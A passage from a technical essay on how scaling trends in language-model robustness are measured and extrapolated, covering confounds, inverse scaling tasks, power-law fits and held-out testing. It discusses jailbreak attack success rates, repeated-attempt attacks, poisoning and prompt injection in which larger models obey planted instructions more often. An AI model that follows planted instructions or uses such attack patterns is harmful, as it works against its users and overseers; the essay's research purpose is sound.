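The models also differ in how they were trained. Pal's Llama models come from two generations, and he notes that his larger models tend to be newer or better aligned. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public datasets and left the base models and the rest of the training unchanged. The average ASR, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%. This 24-point drop is almost as large as the 29-point difference between their models with 150 million and one billion parameters, so a developer who used better safety data for its larger models could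 produce a steep trend even if size had no effect.

Pal used published jailbreak prompts without adapting them to each model. Safety datasets often include such prompts, and Chang and colleagues removed 18 of 114 jailbreak templates from their test because prompts built on them also appeared in the training data. If larger models were trained on more published jailbreaks, their attack success rate will be lower on these prompts but not necessarily on new ones.

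Choosing the attack on one model can also bias a comparison between model sizes. In the same study, the best template for one model was also the best for a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe only 27% of the time. A researcher who picks the strongest template on a small model and then uses it at every size will probably overstate how vulnerable the small model is relative to the others, because the template was chosen to work on that model.

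### Settings tuned at small sizes

Developers choose many training settings, called hyperparameters, on small models because tuning large ones costs too much. Luke Metz's *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling* shows what can go wrong. Metz trained simple image classifiers with three hidden layers and used widths of 64, 128 and 256 to choose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. He then trained networks of eight widths at that rate. The loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes over more than a hundredfold range of widths.

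He extended the line by a little more than a factor of ten and trained a network of that width, which did far worse than the line predicted. To find out why, he trained networks of 12 sizes at 12 learning rates, with three random initialisations for each combination, or 432 runs in all. The best learning rate shrank as the networks grew, so a rate that suited the small networks was too high for the large one. With a lower rate, the large network would have come close to the original forecast.

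The problem was not visible in the eight points because the fixed learning rate did little harm at those sizes. Repeating each one with new random initialisations would not have revealed it either, since every repeat would have used the same rate. Metz also points out that even after the learning rate is corrected, other settings, such as its schedule or the ratio of width to depth, might fail at the next tenfold increase in scale.

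His experiment measured ordinary loss, but adversarial training has its own settings, such as the number of attack steps or training rounds. Tuning these only on small models carries the same risk, and so does varying them with model size, as Howe and colleagues did with the number of rounds.

### How a hidden difference bends a curve

Suppose that the true ASR follows a straight line in x = log₁₀ N, and that some other difference between the models adds an amount g(x) that depends only on size:

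measured ASR = α + βx + g(x) + random error.

If g is a straight line with slope γ, the points lie on a line with slope β + γ, and no analysis of these points can separate β from γ. If g is curved, the points follow a curve. The points don't scatter more in either case, because scatter here comes only from the random error. A difference that varies irregularly from model to model would add scatter, but one that changes smoothly with size looks like part of the trend.

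In the hypothetical model family below, size has no effect on the true ASR. But the judge counts incoherent replies as successes, and larger models produce fewer such replies.

| Parameters | True ASR | Incoherent replies | Measured ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 30% | 32% | 62% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 16% | 46% |
| 10 billion | 30% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 billion | 30% | 4% | 34% |

The measured values fit a power law plus a floor perfectly, with an exponent of −0.30 and a floor of 30%. A straight line in log N also fits well (R² = 0.92) and falls by 9 points for each tenfold increase in N. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that scale improves robustness.

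A curve fitted to data points with a hidden difference between them can still forecast the next measurement correctly, as long as that difference keeps changing in the same way. If the trend came from a judge that failed to recognise incoherent replies, it would disappear when the researcher switched to a judge that did recognise them. The curve could also jump between two model sizes if the developer changed its safety data between them, however well the curve fit the earlier points.

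### Pooling model families

Researchers with too few sizes in one family often combine several families. The pooled points can show a trend that none of the families has. Suppose family A has models with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters, all with an ASR of 60%, and family B has models with 10, 100 and 1,000 billion, all with an ASR of 20%. A line fitted to all six points falls by 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, although size makes no difference within either family. Giving each family its own constant, as Bowen and colleagues did for poisoning, yields the correct slope of zero.

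That solution needs at least two sizes from each family. Dorzhiev's five models came from four families, with one model per size class, and he warns that size is confounded with family, safety training and provider. He therefore concludes only that size alone does not guarantee robustness, since one vulnerable large model is enough to show this.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) go further on similar data in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*. They suggest that vaguely written requests lead language models to produce insecure code more strongly as model capacity grows. Their ten models come from many families, and the sizes of four are not public. They list Mixtral-8x7B at 8 billion parameters, while Pal gives its total as 47 billion, a difference of 0.8 decades on the size axis.

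Pooled data can at least show how much model families differ. A straight line fitted to the ten models in Pal's study with known sizes falls by 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the models scatter around it by 12 points. Sampling error and training luck together would account for only about 4 of those points. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences in training and serving. A forecast for a model from a new family has to allow for all of this scatter.

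### What repetition can cure

Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary from one repetition to the next. Suppose a researcher tests five sizes spread evenly over two decades, with the 4.3-point error of a single model and 400 prompts at each size. Suppose a hidden difference also adds 10 points to the ASR at the smallest size and shrinks evenly to zero at the largest, making the fitted slope 5 points per decade too steep. Testing ten models per size instead of one reduces the 95% margin on the slope from 5.3 points per decade to 1.7, but it doesn't correct the slope, so the wrong answer looks more certain.

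| Source of error | What reduces or removes it |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of prompts, random replies | More prompts, more replies per prompt |
| Training luck | More trained models per size, preferably from new pretraining runs |
| Judge error | Human labels for a sample of replies from every model |
| Serving and word-choice settings | The same settings for all, and one model run both ways |
| Safety training | The same safety data for base models of every size |
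| Attack of fixed strength | An attack adapted afresh to each model |
| Hyperparameters | Retuning at each size |
| Mixed families | A separate constant for each family, with several sizes in each |

Random variation between training runs is the source of error that takes the most compute to reduce by repetition. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a model with one billion parameters and 30 to post-train it. A single pretraining run at 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU. Repeating only the post-training helps less than repeating both stages. Four post-training seeds on one base model lower the standard error from 3.4 to 2.9 points, while two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each lower it to 2.4.

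The repetitions also have to cover everything being compared. *HARC* (2026) retrained its own defence with three seeds and found small error bars on a Llama model, but it used only one seed for each competing defence, so we don't know how much the competitors' scores vary between seeds.

Researchers who test released model families can repeat post-training if the developer publishes the base models, but they normally have only one pretraining run per size. They can still account for chance variation between pretraining runs by estimating the error from how far the models scatter around the fitted curve, but this requires more than three or four sizes.

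## Trends that change beyond the fitted range

Even if a study has many model sizes, careful measurements and no hidden differences between its models, the forecast from its curve can be wrong because the trend may change at sizes nobody has tested. The best-known examples come from a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better on most tests. When they do worse, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks that show this pattern. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no higher prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show clearly enough that failure would matter in the real world.

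The organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize tested the submitted tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose training compute spanned more than five orders of magnitude. Participants had no access to some of these models, so they could not tailor a task to them. The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one task, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Another adds "not" to simple questions, so the model must choose whether a beagle "is not a type of" dog or pigeon. On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in the majority of model series.

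### The test with PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then gave the 11 winning tasks to PaLM, a Google language model. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as any model in the contest, and used about five times as much training compute. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss (lower is better).

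| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend, according to Wei and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after misleading examples | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 | Improves |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | U-shaped |
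| Modus Tollens: recognise a valid argument | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction: copy a text with its mistakes | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap: give a famous quotation a new ending | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA: answer a question containing "not" | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a symbol | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | Worsens |
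| Into the Unknown: choose the fact that helps | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | Worsens |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a pattern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Worsens |
| Prompt Injection: ignore a planted instruction (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Worsens |

Four tasks still got worse with size, six were U-shaped (performance fell and then recovered) and one improved.

On the Sig Figs task, a straight line in log N, fitted to the three smaller models, passes within 3 percentage points of each of them. It predicts an accuracy of 21% at 540 billion parameters, but the measured value was 60%. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the task has more than 20,000 questions.

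A U-shape does not mean that the largest model does well. McKenzie and colleagues replied that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Negation QA, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. The same is true of Modus Tollens, so only two of the six U-shaped tasks ended above their starting point. (The starting point is itself a little doubtful, since the 1-billion-parameter model had trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion.)

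The division of the tasks into groups of four, six and one is also not clear-cut. Only Redefine gets worse at every step. Accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression could not keep falling because it had already reached zero. The loss on Prompt Injection improved at the last step, much as accuracy on Memo Trap did, but Wei and colleagues put the two tasks in different categories. With only four model sizes, a single result can determine a task's category. An earlier version of their paper counted one U-shaped task too few because Wei had swapped two results for the 62-billion-parameter model.

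A scaling trend depends on the prompt as well as the model family. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, performance stopped getting worse with model size on all four tasks where it had been declining. Accuracy on Redefine, for instance, stayed between 65% and 69% at all four sizes.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-4 were mixed. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 counts as part of the same series.

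### Distractor tasks

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of the contest's tasks contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. In Negation QA, the distractor task is to answer the question as if it had no "not". A small model can do neither task, so its accuracy is near chance. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to process the "not", so its accuracy falls below chance. A large model can also process the "not" and answers correctly.

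A simple calculation shows how this produces a U. Suppose that each question has two possible answers. A model can do the true task on a share t of the questions and the distractor on a share d. It is right whenever it can do the true task, wrong when it can do only the distractor, and guesses otherwise. If the two abilities are independent, its accuracy is

t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2.

| Model | Distractor, d | True task, t | Accuracy |
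| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy falls and then recovers, even though neither ability ever declines. No one could have predicted the recovery from the scores of the small and medium models, because t was still zero at those sizes. A more flexible formula, such as the broken power law, does not help because the data do not show where to put the break.

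Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues think it fits only some of the tasks. They attribute the results on others to misleading examples in the prompt, which a more capable model might also learn to see through. But larger models may fail at Memo Trap because they remember the famous quotation more strongly, and at Modus Tollens because they imitate human mistakes in the training text. In those cases, McKenzie and colleagues find it hard to predict whether the trend will reverse.

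### Reversals in robustness

Prompt Injection, the contest task closest to a robustness test, requires a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Among the contest's models, performance followed an inverted U as scale increased. The smallest models had a high loss because they could not do the basic task. The loss fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every series as models became better at following instructions, including planted ones. A researcher who tested only the small models would have forecast steady improvement. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing with scale unless developers trained models to tell instructions from other text.

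A test of harmless distractions shows a similar decline. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, asked models to process documents that each contained three stray notes, such as "revise this paragraph". A model passed only if it completed the user's task, used the right format and ignored all three notes. The pass rate of Qwen3 models fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion.

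These figures are for models that answer directly. When Su and colleagues let the models reason first, the pass rate fell for ordinary Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters but rose for all three mixture-of-experts models. The largest model is one of those three, so a forecast from the smaller ordinary models would have wrongly predicted that reasoning lowers its pass rate. Su and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of design from that of size. Training can also move a model off the trend. After training on 2,000 such documents, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 60% to 75.5% in one of the three test formats.

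Sometimes a rate that rises with model size stops rising beyond the fitted range. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports the share of unsafe replies from Gemma-3 models as 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. A straight line in log N fitted to the three smaller models predicts 17.5% for the largest, and a power law fitted to the same three predicts 19.6%. Both forecasts are too high, although the largest model is only a little over twice the size of the next largest.

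### How many trends are predictable

The contest's organisers went looking for unusual tasks, so their results do not show how common irregular trends are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 ordinary ability tests from an earlier study of language models. They plotted the score on each test against the models' loss on a reference text and looked for a smooth curve of the form

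score = a · exp(c · loss) + b.

Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) followed such a curve closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: scores that got worse as the loss improved, scores that changed direction, scores too noisy to follow a clear curve, scores with no trend, and scores that stayed low and then rose steeply. Curves in the last group are hard to extrapolate from their flat part.

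Small changes to a study could also alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores changed direction and the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one test, changing the reference text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

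The 39% figure does not apply directly to robustness curves, because it comes from one collection of ability tests, with scores plotted against loss rather than model size. But an ASR is also a score on a particular set of questions, with its own prompts and scoring rules, so there is no reason to expect it to be more regular. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues add that a better metric can reduce such irregularities but not eliminate them.

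Reversals also occur in standard tests of models that read images. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from four families on narrow groups of questions, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one. Of the affected curves, 87% went up and down instead of falling steadily.

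Some of these cases are probably due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 differences were significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the fact that they were picked out of thousands. Other cases are each due to a single unusual model. In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters scored 60% on the jigsaws, while an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model scored 84%.

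### Sums of power laws

A forecast can also fail without any reversal. An overall failure rate is often an average over several kinds of failure, and each kind may change with size at its own rate. Even if every kind follows an exact power law, the total does not. Take the sum

F(N) = N^0.2 + 0.01 N^1.2,

with N in arbitrary units. The second term is only 1% of the first at N = 1, but it grows ten times faster per decade. The last column of the table gives a power law fitted to the values at N = 1, 10 and 100, as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

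| N | F | Local slope | Fitted power law, 0.93 N^0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.29 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.70 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 43.8 | 1.11 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 637 | 1.19 | 22.9 |

The fit looks good on the three points, with an R² of 0.97 and a largest error of about 19%. But at N = 10,000 it predicts 23, and the true value is 28 times higher. A line through only the two largest of the three points is steeper but still predicts only 42.

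Canale proves that this error always goes in the same direction. Write the total as

F(N) = a₁N^(α₁) + a₂N^(α₂) + …,

where every a is positive and every exponent α is constant. The slope of F on logarithmic axes at size N is an average of the exponents. Each exponent's weight in the average is its term's share of the total:

local slope = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …, with wᵢ = aᵢN^(αᵢ) / F(N).

As N grows, the terms with larger exponents make up more of the total, so the average exponent shifts towards them. The slope rises with ln N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative. In the example, the two terms are equal at N = 100, so the slope there is 0.7, the midpoint of 0.2 and 1.2, and it is rising at a rate of 0.25 per unit of ln N.

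On logarithmic axes, the total therefore curves upwards, unless all the exponents are equal and the total is itself a power law. A least-squares line lies below such a curve at both ends of the fitted range and above it in the middle. The gap keeps growing beyond the largest tested size, so the fitted power law underestimates F at every larger size. This holds for exact values, but random error in a few measurements can hide the pattern.

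The result also covers exponents that are negative or zero. A floor is a term with an exponent of zero, which is why the power law without a floor gave forecasts that were too low for the invented family with a 4% floor. A rising term does more damage. Suppose that an ASR averages over two kinds of attack, one that larger models resist better and one that works better on them, and that

ASR = 40% · N^(−0.5) + 2% · N^0.2.

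The attack success rate falls from 42% at N = 1 to 16% at N = 10 and 9% at N = 100, but has risen to 13% by N = 10,000. A power law fitted to the first three values predicts 1.8% at N = 10,000.

Canale measured how much training compute it took to correct risky attitudes that Qwen2.5 models expressed when asked. From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the compute grew overall as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. But the local slopes rose toward 1 among the larger models in that range, so the overall exponent probably understates the compute needed to correct even larger models. A mixture would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

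Undetected failures add to the error in a fitted exponent if they grow at least as fast as the detected ones. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Canale fitted an exponent of 0.91 to the failures that a test had detected. The exponent for those failures eventually approached 1.15, and the exponent for all failures approached 1.30. The error from undetected failures can disappear or reverse if the failures that are hardest to detect grow slowest.

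### When the bias reverses

A sum of positive power laws can fall and then rise, but it cannot rise and then fall. It therefore cannot fit the error rate on Sig Figs, which peaked at 62 billion parameters, or the jailbreak success rates that *JailBound* found to be highest for mid-sized models. Canale notes that fits to small models can overestimate the exponent when some kinds of failure level off or disappear at larger sizes.

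A rising ASR, for example, has to level off before it reaches 100%. In the next table, larger models are easier to attack, and every tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds that an attack succeeds by exactly ten. The last two columns show curves fitted to the three smallest models.

| Parameters | True ASR | Expected successes in 400 attempts | Power law | Straight line in log N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
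| 10 million | 0.04% | 0.2 | 0.04% | −0.5% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 1.6 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | 3.8% | 15 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 29% | 114 | 38% | 5.2% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 320 | 372% | 7.1% |

The power law fits the three small models almost perfectly but predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of 372%. The straight line predicts 7% where the true value is 80%. Only a logistic curve would be right, because this family was constructed to follow one.

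Saturation near zero also hides a trend. A test with 400 attempts would probably record no successes against the smallest model and one or two against the next smallest, so both would look safe. Those two results would give no reason to expect that a model with 100 billion parameters fails four times out of five. Saturation near 100% hides a trend in the same way, as in the Tk-Instruct poisoning experiment.

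### An exponent that drifts

The clearest measurements of a drifting exponent come from repeated attempts at the same request, with results plotted against the number of attempts n on one model instead of against model size. Earlier studies reported that results follow a power law in n. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested this with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each.

The share of requests that had resisted every attempt so far was measured against the number of attempts, n. The exponent ν in n^(−ν) rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at roughly 100 to 1,000 attempts, and it never settled at a fixed value. If the share had followed a power law, ν would have been the same at every n.

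Simple probability explains why the exponent rises. If a request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the probability that it has still not succeeded after n attempts is 0.95ⁿ. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve is about −0.05n, so the apparent exponent is 0.1 after 2 attempts and 5 after 100. Requests differ in difficulty, and the hard ones slow the fall in the average share that have not yet succeeded, so the exponent rises more slowly. A particular spread of difficulties would produce a true power law, but Biroli's data fit a different spread, for which the exponent keeps growing slowly.

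A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts overestimates how many requests a model will keep resisting. In predicting the share still resisted at up to 10,000 attempts, such fits were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. Biroli's own formula, which has five constants and lets the exponent change, stayed within a factor of about 1.2.

The size of the test set also bends the curve. After enough attempts, only the hardest request is left, and the average follows that request's exponential curve. The apparent exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100. For one model, this change began at around 100 attempts with a lenient judge, but at about 20,000 with a stricter judge, according to the fitted formula. Earlier work interpreted a similar bend as a change in how models fail, whereas Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests.

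These results affect comparisons between model sizes, though they do not show how an exponent changes with size. According to Biroli's formula, a model whose requests vary widely in difficulty can be easier to attack than another in a few attempts but harder in many. A curve of ASR against model size could therefore slope in opposite directions at 10 and 10,000 attempts.

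## How to test an extrapolation

Testing whether a trend continues beyond the fitted points requires a larger model that was not used in the fit, because no statistic calculated from those points can show it. Researchers can usually run this test with the models they already have, by leaving out the largest, forecasting its result from the others and measuring the error. The procedure has five steps.

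1. Before looking at the results, write down the curve, the fitting method, the attack, the prompts, the judge and the size of error that would count as a failure.
2. Set aside the largest model, including every training run of it, and fit the curve to the rest.
3. Forecast the largest model's ASR, with a prediction interval.
4. Make a plain guess for the same model without the curve, and compare the errors.
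5. Move the cut-off down one size, forecast every model above it, and repeat until too few sizes remain for a fit.

### Why the largest model has to be left out

Holding out a random share of the data, as is standard in most of machine learning, mostly tests interpolation for a scaling curve. If a study has several runs at each size, some runs of a given size end up in the fit and others in the test, so the test measures only how much runs of the same size differ. Leaving out a middle size is a slightly harder test, but the fit still has measurements on both sides of the gap.

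Suppose, for example, that a researcher overlooks the 4% floor in the invented model family and fits a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Sizes in the fit (billions) | Size forecast | Decades beyond the fit | Forecast | True ASR | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 1, 100 | 10 billion | None | 13.9% | 13.0% | 7% too high |
| 0.1, 1, 10 | 100 billion | 1 | 7.3% | 8.5% | 14% too low |
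| 0.1, 1, 10 | 1 trillion | 2 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 33% too low |
| 0.1, 1, 10 | 10 trillion | 3 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 54% too low |

The curve is wrong in every row, but leaving out the middle size hardly reveals it.

The error grows with every decade, so decades are the natural unit for the distance of a test:

distance = log₁₀(size of the held-out model / size of the largest fitted model).

An extrapolation's distance is better measured in decades of model size, or factors of ten, than in added parameters. Adding 18 billion parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model covers 0.36 decades, while adding them to a 0.5-billion-parameter model covers 1.6. The share of models held out is also a poor measure, because it doesn't depend on their sizes. A successful test over 0.3 decades supports forecasts over about that distance, but it only weakly supports a forecast like the one Liu and colleagues made for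 search models, which reached 3.3 decades past their largest BERT.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, found a real case in which the curve that best fitted the data did not extrapolate best. They trained an image classifier on up to 500 million images and fitted a power law plus a floor to its error rate. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided over that range, and the curve with exponent −0.24 fitted best. But the curve with exponent −0.40 best predicted the results for one to two billion images. They therefore argue that researchers should judge a scaling law by its extrapolation error instead of reporting only the best-fitting constants.

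They then compared several types of curve on about 90 tasks, fitting the lower half of each range and testing on the upper half. Each test therefore extrapolated by at most a factor of two (0.3 decades), in training data or training time rather than model size. Even so, the choice of curve sometimes made a large difference. For translation models, a power law without a floor missed the loss by roughly 20%, and one with a floor missed by 1% to 6%. On ten language tasks with noisier scores, the two curves did about equally well. ASRs are noisy too, so a short test may not distinguish a curve with a floor from one without.

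### The prediction interval

A forecast without an interval is hard to fail, because there is no agreed point at which it becomes wrong. For a straight line in x = log₁₀ N, the standard 95% prediction interval is

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)²/S).

Here m is the number of fitted sizes, x̄ is the average of their logarithms, S is the sum of the logarithms' squared distances from x̄, and x₀ is the logarithm of the new model's size. The scatter of the points around the line is s, and t is the multiplier for m − 2 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own deviation from the trend, 1/m for error in the line's height, and the last term for error in its slope. Only the last term grows as x₀ moves away from x̄. All three terms assume that the trend is a straight line.

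The five distilled DeepSeek models are a convenient example. The table gives forecasts for two of the attacks on the 32-billion-parameter model, from lines fitted to the four smaller models. It also gives two simple guesses, the ASR of the largest of those four and their average ASR. The average is the natural guess if size makes no difference.

| Attack | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured | Largest fitted model | Average of the four |
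| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-CoT | 50.4% | 47% to 54% | 51.7% | 46.0% | 42.3% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 5% to 82% | 55.3% | 35.9% | 39.3% |

Both forecasts came closer than either guess, and both intervals contain the measured value. The GCG interval ran from 5% to 82% and would have contained almost any result, so containing the measured value means very little there. The H-CoT forecast was a more meaningful test because it could easily have failed.

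Moving the cut-off down to 8 billion parameters leaves three models in the H-CoT fit. The line then forecasts 46.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with a measured 46.0%, and 51.2% for the largest. The intervals widen to ±8 and ±10 points, mainly because the critical t value rises from 4.3 to 12.7.

The H-CoT interval in the table is probably too narrow. The four models scatter around the line by only 0.5 points, but an ASR near 45% measured on 400 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points from sampling alone. When the observed scatter is smaller than the known sampling error, it makes sense to use the sampling error. With 400 prompts per model, the interval would then be about 7 points either way instead of 3.5. The example is also a favorable test, because the H-CoT results were already known to lie close to a line.

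A single correct forecast is weak evidence, even when its interval is narrow. If the 95% intervals are well calibrated, about 19 in 20 should contain the measured value, which can't be checked on one model. Moving the cut-off between fitted and held-out models gives more forecasts, but they share most of their data, so they are not independent tests. Repeating the whole procedure on other model families gives better evidence.

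### Plain guesses

If a fitted curve predicts no better than a simple guess, the test hasn't shown that the curve can extrapolate. For loss, simple guesses are easy to beat. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) tested the guess that the largest language model in a family would do no better than the smaller ones. That guess was off by 18% on average.

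For robustness, simple guesses can be much harder to beat. For the Gemma-3 models in *SSP-Bench*, repeating the 12-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe replies would have forecast the largest model's rate better than either the straight line or the power law. In families where size makes little difference, as *HarmBench* found for jailbreaks, repeating the last value may be the best forecast.

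### Choosing the curve beforehand

Held-out models can also help to choose between curves. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits curves to models trained with less than a set amount of computation and compares the curves' errors on larger runs. The curve with a floor consistently predicted the larger runs more accurately than the one without.

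A model that helped to choose the curve can't independently test it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, for example, chose an exponent of −0.40 because it matched the results for one to two billion images, so only results for still more images could test it. A study with enough model sizes can use one large model to choose the curve and a larger one to test it. With five sizes, it is better to choose the curve in advance and report what the other curves would have predicted.

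*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between the points and the curve. A regular pattern in them, like the one left by fitting a straight line to a sum of power laws, suggests that the formula is missing something.

### Farseer

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually thorough test of this kind in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million GPU-hours, and fitted a formula for loss that they call Farseer. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate. Farseer lets that rate depend on model size, which brings the total number of constants to nine.

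Li, Zheng and colleagues kept models with 6.4 billion parameters out of every fit and raised the size cut-off for the fitted models from 1.9 to 5.4 billion. The error on the held-out models fell almost steadily, from 0.60% to 0.06%. The last column below is a guess calculated from their published formula for models trained on 128 billion tokens.

| Largest model in the fit | Decades to 6.4 billion | Farseer's error | Error from reusing the largest fitted model's loss |
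| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 billion | 0.53 | 0.60% | 7% |
| 5.4 billion | 0.07 | 0.06% | 0.9% |

Raising the cut-off adds models to the fit, but it also shortens the distance the fit has to extrapolate. Farseer's error fell by a factor of ten, but the plain guess improved by a factor of eight without any fitting, so most of Farseer's gain probably came from the shorter distance. A researcher would have to keep the distance fixed to measure what the extra models contribute. Farseer was still more than ten times as accurate as the guess at both cut-offs.

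The Farseer paper also forecasts six runs outside the fitted range. On the largest, a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's error was 0.47%. The paper describes this model as more than an order of magnitude beyond the fitted scales, but its grid of models goes up to 6.4 billion parameters, so if the fit used the whole grid, the model was only 0.6 orders of magnitude larger than the largest fitted model. Over the six runs, the average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Adding larger models to the fit reduced Farseer's error at 25.1 billion parameters but left the older formula's error high, because more data does not correct a formula with the wrong shape.

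Forecasting loss succeeded here, under conditions that robustness studies rarely have. The models shared one design with fixed proportions, and the researchers set the learning rate for each size by a rule and measured loss on 30 million tokens.

### Canale's case study

There is no equivalent of Farseer for robustness, but Canale has taken his fit to the adversarially trained Pythia spam classifiers through most of these steps. In that fit, the compute needed for defence grew as N^0.60.

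His registration covered the protocol, the code and the decision rule. Howe and colleagues had already published their conclusions, so the general direction was known, but registration stopped him from choosing the target, the definition of cost or the curve to suit the result.

The compute for a run includes the search for attacks as well as the training. A run met the target only if its ASR fell to 10% or lower and was still there at the next checkpoint, with accuracy on ordinary messages within 2 points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues had tested the classifiers only every few rounds, so the data show only that a run reached the target between two checkpoints. Canale therefore fitted the power law to ranges of compute rather than exact values. He also simulated the design and found that the usual 95% intervals would contain the true exponent only 90% to 92% of the time, so he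 used wider ones.

The rule compares the exponent with 1 because all Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, which makes their pretraining computation proportional to N. If the whole interval lies below 0.9, the computation needed for defence grows more slowly than pretraining computation, and the verdict is "scaling helps". If the whole interval lies above 1.1, defence computation grows faster. If the interval crosses 0.9 or 1.1, the result is undetermined. He used wider intervals for the verdicts to allow for running eight analyses, four tasks with two training methods each.

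| Task | Sizes | Exponent | Interval for the verdict | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
| Comparing word lengths | 7 | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

Spam passed by a hundredth. Its defence cost fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

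The other four analyses used classifiers trained against a weaker attack that inserts random text. None of these classifiers got the attack success rate down to 10% at any size (the lowest values were 15% to 35%), so no curve could be fitted for reaching that level. A scaling exponent depends on the training method as well as the model family.

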